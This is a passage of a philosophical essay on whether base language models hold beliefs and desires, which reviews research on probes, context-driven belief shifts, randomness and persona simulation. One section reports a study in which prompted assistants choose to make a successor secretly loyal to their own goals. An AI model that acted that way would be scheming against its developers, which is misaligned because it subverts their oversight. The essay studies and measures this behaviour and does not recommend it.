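The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein say that, for interpretationists, a system has both beliefs and desires or neither.

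Frankish makes the same point with an example. Someone who believes he is in mortal danger won't do anything about it unless he wants to stay alive.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. A model that only converses also has no actions apart from its words, so we can't look for actions that contradict them.

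If we know only that a base model believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv, we can't predict how it will complete "Balzac was married in". An honest biographer would write "Berdychiv", someone composing false answers for a quiz might write "Paris", and a novelist could write almost anything. To predict "Berdychiv", we must also assume that the writer wants to tell the truth. People who say that beliefs help them predict base models but goals don't are probably assuming this goal without noticing.

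### A single desire behind every text

One could still attribute beliefs to a base model by also attributing a desire simple enough to apply to every prompt. Frankish does this for chatbots by attributing to them a wish to play the chat game, but base models don't play that game consistently. Their desire would have to be something like continuing each text plausibly.

This connects beliefs to completions, because the observer can expect the model to use its information about Balzac as the document's author would. But the design stance already provides that connection, as it did with the wish to predict.

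If a base model has no goals, it is unclear why the information it holds should count as a belief. We can predict what an encyclopedia's entry on Balzac contains if we know the facts, but the encyclopedia believes nothing. A base model can do more, since it may combine facts to complete Sally's letter, but a route planner also combines facts about roads without wanting to travel. On Stalnaker's definition, information becomes a belief only when it guides action towards something the system wants.

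Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that a model has one stable, more substantial goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its contradictory statements might be lies told to achieve it. This idea is hard to apply to a base model because pretraining involves no user to please.

### Beliefs found inside the network

Another option is to look for beliefs in a model's internal activity without first identifying its goals. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a good example, a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it only to predict moves in the board game Othello, using lists of moves, so it was in effect a base model for Othello. The training data did not include the rules or a representation of the board.

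The researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, for each of the 64 squares to predict the square's state from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers left all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model still did equally well on those games, so it must have learned something more general than a list of games.

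A model trained only on prediction can represent the state of a world it has never observed, but whether that representation is a belief depends on how the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein think current models have robust internal representations, but they say that even on Fodor's view, a belief generally can't be fully separated from desires. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, and it might use the same representation to predict the moves of a player who was trying to lose.

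*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives further reasons for caution about using probes to identify beliefs. In the Othello work, labelling squares as "mine" and "yours" gave very different results from labelling them as black and white, so what a probe finds depends partly on which concepts the researchers try. One early probe for whether a model represents a statement as true failed on statements containing "not". Later probes did better, but a probe could still be detecting what most people say or what experts believe, rather than what is true. These are particularly hard to separate in a base model because predicting text requires information about all three.

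### Beliefs that belong to characters

If the beliefs belong to the characters and authors in the text, missing desires are not a problem, because characters such as David have both beliefs and desires. The asymmetry between the two then disappears, though the characters still share more beliefs than desires. Linda, David and the author of a travel guide all know that Paris is in France, but they have few ambitions in common. An observer who notices the shared knowledge may attribute it to the model, while attributing each ambition to one character. This seems the best explanation of why attributing beliefs to the model appears more useful than attributing desires to it.

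Even the shared knowledge has exceptions. If the prompt is a medieval treatise on the heavens, a good base model will write that the sun goes round the earth, and an observer who expects this is thinking about what the treatise's author believed.

### The case for the whole set of attitudes

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to a language model without also attributing goals. They observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They take reliably correct answers as evidence of knowledge, and knowing something entails believing it. Answering a question is also an action, which they take as evidence of an intention, and intending to do something entails having the goal of doing it. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, plans and other mental states.

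They offer each step as evidence that other evidence could outweigh. They don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving the right way, so Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of conversations, doesn't refute them. It shows only that the evidence can mislead.

Cappelen and Dever call someone who accepts that a model answers questions but refuses to go further an atomist. They imagine a man who asks Claude for the capital of Spain, agrees that it answered correctly, and denies that it knows the answer. He then has no explanation for why Claude keeps getting such questions right. Someone who ascribes beliefs to a model but no goals goes further than the atomist, but also needs a reason for stopping there.

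There is a fairly good reason to doubt that a base model's answers show an intention to answer. Base models often don't answer questions. One asked for the capital of France might write a question about Germany. A base model does produce an answer when the prompt makes one the likely continuation, but developers trained it to continue quarrels and forgeries in the same way.

Cappelen and Dever's own account of goals leads to a similar result. They argue that training can give a model aims much as evolution gave the heart the aim of circulating blood, since both processes keep what scores well. They think ChatGPT came to aim at truth in this way. But pretraining scores a model on matching the text, and when the text is false, the model scores better by predicting the falsehood. If pretraining gives a base model any aim, that aim is to predict text.

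*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also sets a demanding standard for desire. It lists typical features of desire and counts a system as having desires if it has enough of them. A system that wants something tends to do what it believes will get it, takes pleasure in seeming to get it, thinks it good, and notices information relevant to it. A base model shows little sign of these features, except in the characters it simulates.

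Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, and leave open whether even chatbots and agents have desires. As evidence for desires, they cite a study in which GPT models played games about sharing money. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers after it had played the person who receives them. They also find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of desires, since these agents break a task into parts, test their work and change the plan when it fails. But a user sets the agent's goal, each session begins afresh, and the agent's tendencies come from several kinds of training that may not add up to one set of desires. The evidence for desires comes from systems with much more than pretraining, so it gives little support to the claim that base models have them.

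### Sixteen answers from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. They interpret this number, z, as the model's degree of belief.

The cases came from three domains. In one, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

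Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and gave the model 16 prompts about each case. In three prompts, they asked how likely something was. In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of the thirteen gave no guidance. The others stated a probability above which to act, offered a bet, or specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

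These versions should agree. If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, its expected gain is:

z · r − (1 − z)

A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has a positive expected value when the probability of disease, z, is greater than 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used wins of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that assigns a 15% probability to disease should accept the bets that win 9 or 19 points and decline the other two. It should follow the same pattern when a prompt states the thresholds directly.

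They linked z to the probability P of a "yes" decision by a simple formula:

ln [P/(1 − P)] = α + β · ln [z/(1 − z)]

They fitted α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The restriction matters because a single number can encode any pattern of answers if the formula is flexible enough, just as a reward function can be constructed to match any behaviour.

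After fitting the formula on some cases, Smolin and Wilder tested it on new ones. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. Their main score was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

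For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third. Asking one of the best models for a single numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

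Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They don't identify any of these as pretrained only. Their prompts asked for reasoning followed by an answer in an exact format, which suits post-trained models. They seem to use "base model" to mean a model's weights considered apart from any one conversation. Their results are good evidence that one degree of belief can summarise many of a capable model's answers, but they don't show whether this holds before post-training.

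The results also don't show that beliefs predict decisions without desires. Twelve of the thirteen decision prompts supplied the desire by giving a threshold or the payoffs, which is why the belief could predict the decision.

The prompt that gave no guidance could help measure a desire. If a model begins to recommend screening when z reaches 10%, it is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. A researcher could adapt this to base models by writing clinical notes that stop just before the doctor's estimate or decision, with a cautious specialist as the author in one version and a doctor at a hospital short of money in another. If z stayed much the same for each patient while the threshold changed with the doctor, the researcher would have measured the asymmetry, in which the doctors share beliefs but have separate desires.

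### When the context changes the answer

Such a result would require beliefs to remain fairly stable from one text to another. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's beliefs by its statements and its choice of actions, and counts any change after the model has read more text as a shift. The extra text may be an attempt at persuasion or just material the model reads while doing research.

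Smith and colleagues found that even a short instruction can have this effect. When they told Gemini, Google's model, that it was a different model called Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In more obviously fictional scenarios, a message saying that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that some prompts seem to change a model's beliefs, while others only get it to role-play.

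Smolin and Wilder found a milder kind of instability. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reasoning from a different run still helped to predict the answers, though usually less well than reasoning from the same run. So some of what looks like belief is common to all runs of a model, and some arises during a single run.

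Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. Changing one's mind is not a problem in itself, since a believer should respond to evidence, but it matters what the new text is evidence of. A person who reads a page claiming that the moon landings were fake gets evidence, however poor, about the moon landings, whereas a base model continuing the page mainly gets evidence about who is writing.

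Suppose there is an 80% chance that a conspiracy theorist's next paragraph repeats the claim that the moon landings were faked, and a 2% chance that any other author's does (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that reading the page raises the chance that the author is a conspiracy theorist from 5% to 90%. If we average over the possible authors, as with the ruthless and loyal Davids, the chance that the next paragraph repeats the claim rises from about 6% to 72%, whether or not the landings happened.

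A base model's statements are probably weaker evidence of what it believes than an assistant's statements are. An assistant usually has a default character, which developers have usually trained to be truthful. A base model has no default character, and pretraining rewards it for continuing a false text with more falsehoods. Its internal activity could still represent the truth while it does this, since it would need the truth to predict a critic's reply to the text.

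*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* offers a useful comparison with what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs are supposed to stay the same across contexts and change with evidence, while acceptance varies with the practical situation. A base model that affirms a conspiracy theory on one page and denies it on the next looks more like it is accepting claims, as the lawyer does, than repeatedly changing its beliefs.

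A researcher could test whether the model retains the accurate history while writing a conspiracy page by letting the page run for several paragraphs and then adding the heading "Correction from the editor". If the model then gave the accurate history, it would have kept that information while writing the opposite. If the errors continued under the editor's name, and under the names of other careful authors, the page would have changed more than the model's inference about the author.

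## Which stance best predicts what a base model writes

For a base model, the nearest practical equivalent of Dennett's physical stance is to run a copy of the model. This works equally well for any kind of text, including nonsense, but it takes a separate calculation for every prompt. An observer who wants to avoid that calculation needs the design stance or the intentional stance, and which one works better depends on what the model is writing.

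The table below has two columns for the intentional stance because an observer can apply it to the whole model or to a character or author in the text. The column for the whole model assumes that the model wants to carry out the request in the prompt, since assuming that it wants to predict text would give the same predictions as the design stance.

| The prompt calls for | Design stance | Intentional stance, whole model | Intentional stance, character or author | Most useful |
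|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's decision | The usual ending for such a story | No particular decision | Whatever serves the character's goals | Character, if the prompt reveals a motive |
| A factual answer | The answer such documents usually give | The truth | What the speaker believes and is willing to say | Speaker, if the speaker is wrong; otherwise any |
| Computer code | The usual code for such a file | Code that works | Code that does what the programmer wants | Programmer, allowing for common slips |
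| A random number | A blend of human and machine choices | An even spread | A human favourite, such as 7 | Design |
| A rare sentence | Slips towards commoner wording | The exact sentence | The exact sentence, if the speaker is careful | Design |
| A continuation of garbled or repetitive text | More of the same | An attempt to make sense of it | Nothing, because there is no speaker | Design, with some knowledge of the mechanism |
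| A reply from an "assistant" | What assistants do in the training text | Help for the user | Whatever that sort of assistant would want | Design and character together |

The last column is a judgement. Researchers have tested some of these cases on base models and others only on post-trained ones.

### Stories, facts and code

The intentional stance is most likely to predict what a base model writes when the text is a story and the prompt reveals a character's motive. David's secret ambition gave us a reason to expect a lukewarm reference. If the prompt had said only that two former colleagues met for lunch, we would have predicted the continuation better from how such stories usually go.

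The stances mostly predict the same answers to factual questions, because nearly every document that names the capital of France names Paris. Their predictions differ when the speaker is wrong. For example, a child's worksheet might give Sydney as the capital of Australia, Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Toronto as the capital of Canada. The next question is about Switzerland. An observer who thinks the model wants to answer correctly would expect Bern. An observer taking the design stance would expect another mistake but couldn't easily say which one. An observer who considers the child's beliefs would notice that all three answers are the country's biggest city, and would expect Zurich.

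Code usually has a purpose, which the function's name often shows. If a prompt stops just after the name "count_vowels", an observer will make the same prediction by thinking about what the programmer wants as by remembering how people usually write such functions. The predictions differ for "count_vowels_except_first", because most code that counts vowels counts all of them, but this programmer wants to leave one out. If the model is good at coding, the programmer's goal is the better guide. Otherwise, the observer should expect the model to write the common version.

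### Rare sentences

There is good evidence that language models err toward likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we should try to understand a language model by asking what problem its training prepared it to solve. They call this the teleological approach. It is close to the design stance, since the "goal" they ascribe to a model is its training task. They used it to predict that models would be more accurate when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

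One such task was to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a sequence of words, it got 97% and 53% right. How common the task was also mattered. A cipher that moves each letter thirteen places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that moves each letter twelve. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the thirteen-place cipher, but decoded the same sentence from the twelve-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

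Bayes' rule suggests why this might happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the right one before the model reads the coded message, and the model's imperfect decoding favours the right one by 100 to 1. The odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. If a better model's decoding favours the right sentence by 100,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the right one. On this account, better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and the mistakes they still make should also favour common sentences.

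Later work fits this. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word in a list began with "i", it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. It made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

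GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 were all post-trained, so these experiments show that a tendency from pretraining can survive later training. They don't measure how strong the tendency is in a base model, but there is no obvious reason for it to be weaker there. An observer who predicts a base model's story by imagining its expert code-breaker will expect a perfect solution. The design stance predicts better because it lets the observer anticipate the direction of the mistakes.

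### Random numbers and games

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. In one test, they prompted each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 usable answers per model.

If a model wanted to do as the prompt asked, it would give each of the eleven numbers about 9% of the time. If it answered like a person, it should give 7 more often than that, because people tend to favour 7. The base models spread their answers much more evenly than the post-trained versions did, though 7 was still their most common answer. Llama's standard post-trained version answered 7 most of the time.

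The base models' answers look like a blend of numbers that people chose and numbers that computers generated. Web text contains both, and the prompt doesn't show which kind comes next. Suppose a fifth of the matching texts come from people who pick 7 in 30% of cases, and the rest from computers that pick each number equally often. Then 7 would come up about 13% of the time and each of the other numbers about 9%. West and Potts didn't test this explanation, but it follows naturally from the design stance.

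The models were also asked for ten random numbers in a row. A random list of this kind most often contains three repeats, and only about one list in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often. The post-trained versions most often produced none, presumably because people think a list with repeats looks less random.

In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that would beat the model's most likely move. The model's chance of losing a round was therefore the probability of that most likely move. A player choosing each move with equal probability would lose a third of the rounds. The larger base model lost 49%, and its standard post-trained version lost 67%. Assuming that either model wanted to win would therefore have predicted its moves poorly. The post-trained versions were also more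 predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a common human habit that the base models didn't consistently show.

The post-trained models resembled a human player more closely than the base models did, which is surprising because the base models had trained only on existing text, most of it by people. A possible explanation is that an observer who imagines a particular human player assumes the prompt has settled who is playing, which may not be true for a base model.

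### Garbled and repetitive prompts

A page of random letters has no speaker whose wishes an observer could use to predict what comes next. An observer taking the design stance would expect more random letters or a sudden switch to ordinary text. Knowing something about the mechanism helps predict repetition, since induction heads make a model more likely to copy whatever followed the last time the same text appeared.

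A simple rule that a model will keep copying earlier text can fail. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured the probability of a repeated word in 13 language models. The probability generally rose over the first repetitions and then fell. The size of the fall depended much more on the model and the surrounding sentence than on how common the word was. If base models share this pattern, an observer who expects the repetition to continue will be right at first and wrong more often later, and attributing a goal to the model would not help them predict the change.

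### Base models as mixtures of speakers

Conversation is a better subject for the intentional stance because someone is always speaking. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training text. The probability of a reply is an average over the speakers who might give it, as in the example of the ruthless and loyal Davids. The paper defines a speaker as a person in a particular state, with current emotions, beliefs and goals.

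Kang and colleagues compared seven base models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, with post-trained versions of the same models. Each model read part of a real conversation and wrote the next turn for one of the human speakers, eight times per conversation. The conversations came from five collections, including Reddit threads, people's chats with AI systems, and trip-planning conversations between two people.

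One measure compared the whole set of generated turns with the whole set of real ones, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. On three of the collections, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and post-trained models scored much lower. But the measure ignores which turn belongs to which conversation, so shuffling the replies would leave the score unchanged. In another comparison, which does depend on the conversation, the base models predicted the real replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted their own replies far better than the real ones.

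The trip-planning conversations show how goals affect what a speaker writes. Each traveller had a private list of wishes, and one list included outdoor seating because of COVID. When the planner opened by asking how this traveller was, the real person said all was well and thanked the planner. The base model wrote almost the same thing. The post-trained model returned the greeting and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the conversations, people mentioned an average of 0.9 wishes per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6.

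An observer who considered only the traveller's wishes would have made the same mistake as the post-trained model, because people also want to be polite and usually deal with one thing at a time. An observer who knows how such conversations normally go can allow for this, so combining the design stance with the intentional stance helps here too.

Kang and colleagues report several ways in which base models fail to imitate people. The models' replies sometimes belong to a different kind of conversation, and in a long exchange they can drift from what the speaker wanted. Getting a model to write as someone with little education is also hard, because it tends to use knowledge that such a person would lack. An observer who reasons carefully about that person's beliefs will then expect mistakes that the model doesn't make.

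Base models don't always match people on single words either. In a cloze test, people fill in a missing word, and researchers count how often they choose each word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites several studies in which language models' predictions differed meaningfully from people's choices. The mixture is therefore an idealisation, and base models come closer to it for some texts than for others.

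### Replies from an assistant

A prompt can also make an AI assistant the speaker. *Alignment Pretraining* gave base models with 6.9 billion parameters prompts that described them as AI assistants. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor either share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals.

Removing most discussion of AI from the training data cut the misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding text about well-behaved AIs cut them to 9%. The researchers had written the added text to match the test questions, so they also used a second set of questions with no matching documents. On that set, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, the model trained on little discussion of AI 22%, and the model trained on the added text 6%. That last model had evidently learned something about how AIs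 behave in general.

An observer can't predict these differences just by asking what an AI assistant would want, because some imagined assistants want power and others want to help. The model's training text indicates which sort it is likely to write. The observer can then use the intentional stance to predict what that assistant will do. A scheming assistant, for example, has an obvious reason to make its successor loyal to itself.

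The differences persisted after all the models had received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on more text about well-behaved AIs.

### The same questions before and after post-training

If base models have stable preferences of their own, those preferences are difficult to find by asking the same questions before and after post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In every set of questions, all three models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time.

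An observer can therefore predict most of the answers by always expecting the first option, without knowing what the questions are about. Liu and colleagues sensibly decline to call these answers preferences, since the models hadn't learned to answer in the required format. *Alignment Pretraining* used base models that were trained on multiple-choice questions and averaged over both orders of the answers, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain its results.

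Liu and colleagues then trained the models on survey answers typical of different groups. For example, they trained eleven versions of Llama on different mixes of answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. Among the versions' answers that matched one party or the other, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. All eleven versions started from the same base model, so nearly all of this difference came from the later training.

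Open-ended questions avoid the problem with option numbers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion to four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. It added "Response:" so that the base models would answer, collected five responses to each question, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. It then repeated the questions throughout post-training.

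Most of the change came early, when the models were learning from examples of good responses. Training the smallest Llama model on real conversations with chatbots raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of that stage. Training the same base model on a set of artificial instructions barely changed the share of neutral answers and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Later training on people's preferences usually made little difference, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values.

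Other comparisons also give no sign of a single set of values that post-training either preserves or removes. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) found that the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B gave more weight to positive emotions than the base version, but the two versions hardly differed in cultural values. The researchers couldn't use their original prompt directly with the base models, which makes such comparisons less exact. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Post-training made Llama and Qwen models more likely to favour the personal preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the cultural norm more often.

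Some researchers use "base model" for a model that has had more than pretraining. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report that the balance between honesty and kindness shifted mostly in the first quarter of preference training. But their "base models" had already learned to follow instructions, so the results don't show what pretraining alone produces.

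A better test for a real base model would put the question in a bishop's diary, an interview with a union leader and an anonymous forum post. The answers would probably change with the speaker, but an opinion that persisted across all three would be some evidence of a preference in the model.

### Preferences that don't become incentives

Even a consistent preference may predict very little outside the test that revealed it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven post-trained models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They used some of the choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and within this test the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the other choices.

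Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If a model wanted its favourite outcomes in the way a person might, it should have written better when one of them was at stake. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each one would fund. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

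The models could write better. Urging them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the writer "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences of winning. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

Shanahan called it harmless to say that a mail server won't talk to the network, partly because nobody then tells the server to try harder. Telling language models to try harder worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The success of "world-class" also makes sense if a model writes as the person described in the prompt would.

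These results come from post-trained models, which have had much more opportunity than base models to acquire their own preferences. If their stated preferences don't motivate them, we should be even more reluctant to infer a motive from a base model's choices. With a base model, one could instead make the prize part of a story. The essay might improve if the essayist in the story cared deeply about the prize, but that would be evidence about the essayist's motives rather than the model's.

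Arghal and colleagues found a different gap in GPT-OSS-20B, also a post-trained model. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. About 97% of its moves were the best available, as one would expect of a system that wanted to reach the square. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. This may be because keys in written puzzles nearly always have a use. An observer who considered only the goal would not have predicted these mistakes, but might have done so knowing that the model had learned from such puzzles.

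### Document first, speaker second

The assistant and trip-planning examples both suggest a two-step strategy. The observer first takes the design stance toward the model to work out what kind of document the prompt begins. They then take the intentional stance toward whoever is speaking in that document. If the prompt could begin several kinds of document, the observer averages over them.

Suppose the prompt is "I have never stolen anything in my life." It could begin a crime novel, a witness statement or a personal essay, with probabilities of, say, 50%, 30% and 20%. A narrator in a crime novel may be lying to a detective, so the observer gives a 60% chance that the speaker turns out to be a thief. The chance is 5% for the witness statement and 30% for the essay, which might be leading up to a confession. The overall chance is 0.30 + 0.015 + 0.06, or about 38%. Adding the heading "Chapter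 One" would raise it to nearly 60%, although the speaker's sentence would be the same.

Shanahan and colleagues recommend something similar for chatbots. They argue that describing chatbots' behaviour as role play lets us use familiar psychological terms without ascribing to the model human characteristics it lacks. The two-step strategy adds a way to work out which role to expect.

*Making the “stance” explicit* suggests that explaining AI systems may require a fourth stance beyond Dennett's three. It compares these systems to large flocks of starlings, whose complicated shapes none of the three explains very well. Researchers who used only those three might overlook similar behaviour in language models.

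The two-step strategy applies one of Dennett's three stances to the model and another to a character, so it doesn't need a fourth. Someone watching a thriller does something similar when they use their knowledge of thrillers to guess that the helpful neighbour is lying, and then think about what the neighbour wants. Dennett saw no inconsistency in using different stances on the same chess computer, but a base model is unusual because the two stances apply to different things.

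A fourth stance would need an assumption of its own. The design stance assumes that a system will work as it should, and the intentional stance assumes that it will act rationally. Assuming that a text will continue in a typical way would still be the design stance, because base models are trained to continue text typically. The best candidates for something new are regularities that nobody would expect from purpose or motive, such as the rise and fall in the probability of a repeated word. So far these are separate discoveries, and nobody has found a general assumption from which an observer could have predicted them.

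The two-step strategy fails when the prompt doesn't resemble any document, as may happen with a garbled prompt, or when the text has no speaker whose desires matter, as with a weather table. It also fails when the model can't write what the speaker would. A child character may show too much knowledge, and a code-breaker may produce a more common sentence instead of the correct one. In long texts, the model's output may stop reflecting the speaker's aims while the observer still remembers them. Observers who don't know the training text may also misjudge which documents are common.

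The strategy also risks becoming impossible to refute. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) takes the view that saying a model can't do something only means that we have failed to find a simulated entity that can. This idea is useful for writing prompts, but an observer could also use it to explain away every failed prediction, by saying afterwards that the speaker was a different sort of person or that the document was a parody. To avoid repeating the mistake about the lectern, the observer has to choose the documents and speakers, and their probabilities, before seeing the completion.

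### A prediction contest

A contest between observers would compare the stances more directly. Researchers would choose one base model whose training text is public, so that they could exclude prompts it might have memorised. They would write 100 prompts for each of the seven kinds of completion in the table, ending each prompt just before the text could continue in either of two ways. They would then run the model 200 times on each prompt and count how often it produced each kind of continuation.

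Five groups of observers would try to forecast those counts. One group would be told that the model continues text as its training text would, and another that the model wants to do what the prompt asks. A third would think about what the speaker believes and wants, a fourth would use the two-step strategy, and a fifth would get no description of the model. All five would practise on the same twenty prompts before forecasting the counts for the rest.

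The researchers could score the forecasts by their loss in bits, as with the hundred stories. Even a perfect forecast has some loss, because the model's completions are random. If the model writes a lukewarm reference 80% of the time, a perfect forecast has an average loss of 0.72 bits per run, and a 50/50 guess has a loss of 1 bit. A description that reduced the loss to 0.79 bits would close about three quarters of the gap. Running a copy of the model many times would close nearly all of it, so the physical stance would be the standard for judging the shorter descriptions.

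Some prompts should come in sets of four. David could want the job or have withdrawn his application, and each version could be written as a short story and as a newspaper report. If thinking about characters helps, the third group should best predict the effect of David's withdrawal. If thinking about documents helps, the first group should best predict the effect of changing the story to a report. The two-step strategy would justify its extra effort only if the fourth group did well on both.

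The main difficulty is that people will think about David's motives whatever description they receive. The researchers could reduce this by asking some groups to follow written rules, such as finding the ten most similar documents in a collection and counting how often each ending occurs. Using language models as observers wouldn't solve the problem, because a model trained on much the same text might predict the completions by producing similar ones.
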